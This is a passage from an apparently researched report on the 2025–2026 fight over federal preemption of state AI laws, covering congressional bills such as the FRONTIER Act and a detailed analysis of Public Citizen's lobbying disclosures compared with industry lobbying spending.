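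The order could not cancel a state law by itself, and the task force still has to persuade a court, so Branch's warning that the leaked draft would "extinguish" state protections was overstated. But lawsuits and the threat of losing money can pressure a state long before a judge rules.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The replacement relies on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

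### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI. Under that statement, federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

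The most detailed proposal came from Congress, where Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use or deploy them.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also replace California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models with federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

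Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included substantial federal duties. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day. Branch's 2025 complaint that congressional Republicans had offered no meaningful alternative to state laws does not apply to this draft.

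Opponents still thought the draft gave up too much. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen's partner in the 2025 petition, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but thought state laws did far more on issues like child safety. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

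On July 23 Obernolte introduced a smaller bill drawn from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan cosponsored, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. State laws on deployers, the protection of minors and government purchasing would survive, along with laws that apply to everyone. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

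The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that this could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between state laws. On November 19 Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", which would keep state laws more protective than the bill and override weaker ones.

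This is close to what Branch asked for in 2025. It leaves open who would decide which law is more protective, a question Broadband Breakfast also raises. One state might require two private audits a year and another a single audit with published results, and it isn't obvious which would protect people better. The AI LEAD Act, which lets states pass "stronger" protections, could lead to the same dispute.

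Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for light federal rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same AI model across the country should not have to follow different rules in each state. Obernolte and his cosponsors make this case for the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Europe provides some support for the argument, since companies that want to expand there may face 27 national systems wherever the European Union has no common rule. Kraus considers this one of Cruz's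 stronger points.

Public Citizen replies that states acted because Congress had not, and that they can respond to new harms faster. This was a good argument against the 2025 moratorium, which would have freed companies from differing state rules without replacing them with national ones. It is weaker against a bill that imposes serious federal duties. The minimum standard that Public Citizen prefers would also leave companies facing stricter rules in some states than in others, and Branch did not discuss what that would cost them.

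A second argument, made in the leaked draft order, is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, so Congress could probably preempt many of these laws. By late November 2026, no court had decided whether the administration could achieve the same result through lawsuits or agency statements. Public Citizen and EPIC have a stronger case against preemption by the administration than against preemption by Congress, because Congress twice declined to pass what the order set out to achieve.

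Cruz also argues that regulation could let China lead the world in AI, and that American internet companies pulled ahead because the United States regulated less than Europe. Kraus points out that most major European tech laws came after the American companies were already dominant, so those laws cannot explain the whole gap.

A trade association's 2025 survey offers more direct evidence. Among small tech businesses developing AI, 59 percent of those in Europe reported that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent in the United States. The results are self-reported, come from a survey that an industry group paid for, and do not separate state laws from federal ones, but they are still a reason to take the burden of regulation seriously.

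Public Citizen dismissed the idea that rules were holding AI companies back by pointing to their record valuations. But a high valuation reflects investors' expectation of large profits, which regulation could still reduce. It is also weak evidence about small companies, which have fewer lawyers to keep track of the rules in fifty states.

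## What the lobbying reports disclose, and how the spending compares

Public Citizen's quarterly reports show that its AI lobbying shifted from deepfakes in 2024 to preemption and company liability in late 2025. They also list some work that its petitions and testimony leave out, including lobbying on two bills about intimate deepfakes. The reports are far less useful for working out how much Public Citizen spent on AI lobbying.

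### AI entries by quarter

Public Citizen files under Senate ID 32362-12. Every report is titled *Lobbying Report*, so the easiest way to tell them apart is by signature date, which also points to the quarter because reports are due 20 days after a quarter ends. The table starts with the reports signed on July 12 and October 15, 2024. Public Citizen signed two reports on July 21, 2025, at 12:37 p.m. and 1:11 p.m., then one on October 20, 2025 and one on January 15, 2026. The table does not cover 2023, the first and last quarters of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025.

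| Signed | Likely quarter | Codes with an AI entry | AI entries | Lobbyists under those codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024 | Q2 2024 | BAN, CPT, CSP, GOV, HCR, TEC (6 of 13) | AI oversight, NO FAKES Act, DEFIANCE Act, election-deepfake bills, AI in health care, FCC labelling plan | Golinger, Harley, Holman, Kemp, Marquez, Milner, Naylor, Perez-Pedemonti, Skerry |
| October 15, 2024 | Q3 2024 | CSP, GOV, HCR (3 of 10) | TAKE IT DOWN Act, Fair AI Act, election-deepfake bills, AI in health care, FCC labelling plan | Golinger, Harley, Holman, Kemp, Marquez, Perez-Pedemonti, Skerry |
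| July 21, 2025, 12:37 p.m. | Unclear | CSP (1 of 10) | "Artificial intelligence safeguards" | Perez-Pedemonti, Skerry |
| July 21, 2025, 1:11 p.m. | Q2 2025 | None of 10 | None | None |
| October 20, 2025 | Q3 2025 | CIV, CPI, CSP (3 of 13) | AI liability, preemption, AI LEAD Act, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, product safety and AI | Branch, Perez-Pedemonti, Skerry, Tracy |
| January 15, 2026 | Q4 2025 | BAN, CPI, CSP (3 of 9) | Preemption in H.R. 1 and the defence bill, AI LEAD Act, SANDBOX Act, data centres, AI companions | Branch, Naylor, Skerry, Tracy |

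BAN stands for banking, CIV for civil rights, CPT for copyright and patents, GOV for government issues, HCR for health and TEC for telecommunications. The last column includes everyone listed under a code, some of whom may have done no AI work.

In the spring of 2024, AI was a small part of many people's jobs at Public Citizen. Craig Holman and two colleagues lobbied on election-deepfake bills, including S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Elizabeth Skerry handled the FCC's plan to label AI content in political ads and the NO FAKES Act, a bill about AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. The lobbying reports' entries on S. 2770 are firmer evidence of work on that bill than Public Citizen's general calls for legislation.

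The 2024 reports also list the DEFIANCE Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bills on intimate deepfakes. None of the later reports in the table lists either one, even though the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. The entries show that Public Citizen lobbied on both bills, but not which side it took. It did disclose its position on some other bills, and the July 2024 report lists regulatory measures under "support for" and "opposition to".

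### The missing moratorium

The most surprising gap is in the spring of 2025, when Public Citizen was fighting the House's moratorium on state AI laws. The second report of July 21 has ten issue codes and no mention of AI. Much of the group's work against the moratorium that quarter, including the petition and a written statement to a House subcommittee, did not have to be reported. The report lists Elizabeth Beavers and Susan Harley for lobbying on "budget reconciliations". That could include conversations about the moratorium, which was part of the reconciliation bill, but the report does not show whether it did.

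Branch does not appear in the report, possibly because Branch spent less than 20 percent of the quarter on lobbying and so did not count as a lobbyist.

The moratorium appears in later reports. In October Public Citizen listed AI advocacy on "liability protections in reconciliation bill" and named five senators, among them John Hickenlooper, Susan Collins and John Cornyn. In January 2026 it listed H.R. 1 with the note "AI Preemption Issue", though the Senate had removed the moratorium on July 1, three months before the quarter covered by that report began. Staff may have recorded the work late, or they may have brought up the earlier fight while lobbying on the defence bill. Reports from a quarter or two after a campaign ends can therefore help in tracing it.

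Public Citizen probably also made a mistake in the first of its two July 21 reports, submitting old text that it corrected 34 minutes later. That report has the entry on AI safeguards, but many of its other entries seem to belong to the first months of 2025 or to the previous Congress, including inaugural funding, nominations to run the health department and the Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024. Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying data, lists both an original and an amended report for the second quarter of 2025. If the first report did contain old text, its AI entry belongs to an earlier quarter.

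The October 2024 and October 2025 reports contain a plainer error. In both, Public Citizen entered all of its current issue codes on the line for subjects it no longer lobbies on, but it continued to use most of them.

### Liability and the sandbox

The October 2025 report lists Branch under the computer-industry code, for AI liability, consumer concerns and preemption. One entry is for "discussing liability frameworks" in the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced on September 29, a day before the quarter ended. Branch may have discussed the bill in those last two days or while the senators were still drafting it, or someone may have entered October work a quarter early. Public Citizen listed the bill again in its January report, although the group was not among the bill's announced endorsers.

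The October report lists Branch as lobbying only the Senate on these subjects, while the January report lists both chambers. The House entry probably reflects something other than Branch's December testimony to a House committee, because testimony is exempt from lobbying disclosure.

Other staff worked on the SANDBOX Act. In January 2026, Skerry and Katherine Tracy were the lobbyists listed under the consumer code, where an entry for drafting an analysis against the bill makes the group's position clear. Bart Naylor, who lobbies on banking, worked on a "crypto and AI sandbox", which may refer to Representative Hill's bill for financial firms.

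Public Citizen continued to lobby on AI in 2026, and its *Lobbying Report* of July 20, 2026 lists preemption, AI legislation and the use of AI in writing regulations.

### Why the total gives no figure for AI

Each report gives a single expense total on line 13 and the accounting method on line 14, and anyone can look these up in the federal database. The table has no column for Public Citizen's totals because confirmed figures are lacking for all twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025. Even a complete set would not show how much the group spent on AI.

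Suppose that Public Citizen had reported $100,000 for each of the last two quarters of 2025. Congress.wiki divides a filing's amount equally among the issues in it, and ranks lobbyists by an equal share of the amount. Applied to AI, simple rules of this kind give very different answers:

| Way of dividing an imaginary $100,000 | October 2025 report | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| By issue code, counting every code with an AI entry | $23,100 | $33,300 |
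| By issue code, counting only the computer-industry code | $7,700 | $11,100 |
| By lobbyist, counting everyone under a code with an AI entry | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| By lobbyist, counting only Branch | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The apparent increase of almost half in AI spending between the two quarters in the first row comes from dividing the money among fewer codes. AI appears under three codes in both quarters, but four other subjects (the budget, the Constitution, labour and the postal service) dropped off the list.

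An issue code can also include very little AI lobbying. In January 2026 the consumer code had four AI entries, one of them for an email to Senate staff about groups working on AI and older people. The EXPERTS Act, a bill about how agencies make regulations, appears fifteen times under the same code. Some of those entries give the length of a meeting, usually half an hour. Public Citizen evidently keeps some records of its lobbyists' time, and such records could support a real estimate for AI, but the law does not require filers to publish them.

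The reported total, allowing for rounding, is therefore only an upper limit on what Public Citizen spent lobbying on AI. If the form showed $100,000, the true total could be as high as $105,000, and AI lobbying could account for any part of that. The whole AI campaign may have cost more, since the total can leave out research, petitions and public events.

Pioneer Public Affairs, a Washington firm, reported $50,000 in income from Public Citizen for the first quarter of 2026 in a filing with the U.S. Senate (2026). Its lobbyist, Charlie Ellsworth, worked on regulatory policy, consumer protection and climate change, and the filing lists no AI bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Public Citizen* shows that Ellsworth, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, lobbied for the group on two earlier regulatory bills but no AI bill. Public Citizen's own total already includes payments to hired lobbyists,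 so adding the firm's income would count the same money twice. Subtracting about $50,000 from that quarter's total slightly lowers the upper limit on what the group could have spent on AI lobbying.

### Public Citizen beside the industry

Public Citizen's latest confirmed quarterly total is $70,000, for the second quarter of 2013, according to Roll Call's *Groups Report Lobbying for Campaign Finance Reform* (2013). That was the most among eight groups that worked on campaign finance and ethics, followed by Common Cause with $30,000. The figure predates Public Citizen's first deepfake petition by ten years, so it gives a rough idea of the size of the lobbying operation but doesn't reflect its AI work.

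InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen* gives a newer figure of $291,755 for the 2024 election cycle, which it credits to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. The figure appears under a heading about political contributions, so it should not be read as lobbying expenses.

Business groups spend far more on lobbying than Public Citizen. The US Chamber of Commerce spent $71.2 million in 2025, more than any other organisation, according to Legis1's *Lobbying Organizations*. The Chamber reported $13.93 million for the second quarter of 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024).

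OpenAI started much smaller, spending $260,000 in the last quarter of 2023, when it hired its first federal lobbyists, and $340,000 in the next quarter, according to Issue One's *As Congress Debates Bipartisan Social Media Safeguards, Tech Giants Dig In*. Some advocacy groups spend not far below that. The AI Policy Network, which wants federal testing and safeguards for advanced AI, reported $124,000 in in-house expenses for one quarter of its first year of federal lobbying, according to Legis1. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported only $10,000 for the second quarter of 2025 in its filing with the U.S. Senate (2025).

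| Organisation | Period | Reported total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 2025 | $71.2 million | Own staff and hired firms |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Q2 2024 | $13.93 million | Method C |
| OpenAI | Q1 2024 | $340,000 | All federal lobbying |
| AI Policy Network | Third quarter of its first year | $124,000 | Own report |
| Public Citizen | Q2 2013 | $70,000 | Own report |
| Project On Government Oversight | Q2 2025 | $10,000 | Method A |

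These totals cover each organisation's lobbying on all issues. Nearly all of the AI Policy Network's lobbying presumably concerns AI, while the Chamber also lobbies on taxes, trade and much else. The Chamber's total also includes state and grassroots lobbying because it reports under Method C. ProPublica warns that some filers include money that does not belong in the reports, such as the cost of other legal work.

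The gap between Public Citizen's spending and the Chamber's is still too wide for accounting differences to explain. If Public Citizen's quarterly spending had tripled since 2013, to $210,000, and half of the Chamber's total for the spring of 2024 had gone to state and grassroots work, the Chamber would still have spent about 33 times as much on federal lobbying. The comparison with AI companies is less certain without confirmed 2025 totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's early figures suggest that a new AI company's lobbying budget could be no more than a few times an advocacy group's.

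An estimate for AI alone would be a better measure of the industry's effort. Bloomberg Government has put income from AI lobbying at almost $130 million. Hired firms are the ones that report income, so the figure presumably excludes the salaries of companies' own lobbyists, as well as Branch's work. Any such estimate also has to account for filings in which AI is one of several subjects. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to the Chamber's $71.2 million. Bloomberg Government puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at about $5.3 billion.

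### Public Citizen's own studies

Public Citizen has mostly counted lobbyists rather than dollars, because it is so hard to tell how much lobbying money goes to AI. For *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), it searched lobbying disclosures from 2019 to 2023 for clients and lobbyists that explicitly mentioned AI or related subjects. It reported more than 3,400 such lobbyists in 2023, twice as many as the year before. Corporations or business-aligned trade groups had hired the vast majority of them.

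Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) repeated the exercise with five years of data, counting lobbyists who reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. According to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), the total for 2025 was 3,570, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* put three-year growth at nearly 170 percent for AI lobbyists and 500 percent for data-centre lobbyists. About 200 software and services companies accounted for 30 percent of the AI lobbyists, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance, media and defence.

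The two studies' counts can't be joined into one series, because the studies must have counted lobbyists differently. Growth of 170 percent to 3,570 lobbyists in 2025 implies a starting count of about 1,300. The first study's figures imply about 1,700 for 2022 and more than 3,400 for 2023, so that starting count matches neither year. The small difference between 3,400 in 2023 and 3,570 in 2025 therefore doesn't show that growth almost stopped, and only the growth rates within each study mean much.

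A head count also gives every lobbyist equal weight. Eagan Kemp, who lobbies for Public Citizen on health care, reported work on "Medicare for All, AI in health care" in 2024. Under the studies' method, Kemp counts as an AI lobbyist just as much as someone who spends the whole year on AI for OpenAI. A lobbyist who spent the year on a data centre's power supply would also count. The claim that one in four lobbyists "work on AI" is true only in the sense that they reported such work at least once.

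The count also leaves out people who lobby too little to be named on the form, such as many chief executives. It does not reflect advertising, research grants or campaign contributions, which can also help a company's cause. Filers do not have to state a position, so the count does not show which companies oppose regulation and which want some of it.

Public Citizen tried to capture more of this in a third study, published during the talks over the defence bill, which put the tech industry's total political spending at $1.1 billion. That figure covers much more than lobbying on AI, since tech companies have many other interests in Washington, from taxes to antitrust. It is better evidence of how much the industry can spend than of how much it spent to block AI laws.

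Public Citizen also lobbies on the issue it is measuring. Its co-president Robert Weissman launched the 2024 study by complaining of corporate lobbyists "running amok", and large numbers were obviously useful to the group while it was trying to stop preemption. Its definitions therefore deserve a close look, though the lobbying counts come from public filings that anyone can search. Moore's article reports the 2026 results without independently confirming them. The broad finding that corporate lobbyists far outnumber public-interest ones on AI is hard to doubt, since Public Citizen listed only four people under codes with an AI entry in each of its last two reports for 2025.
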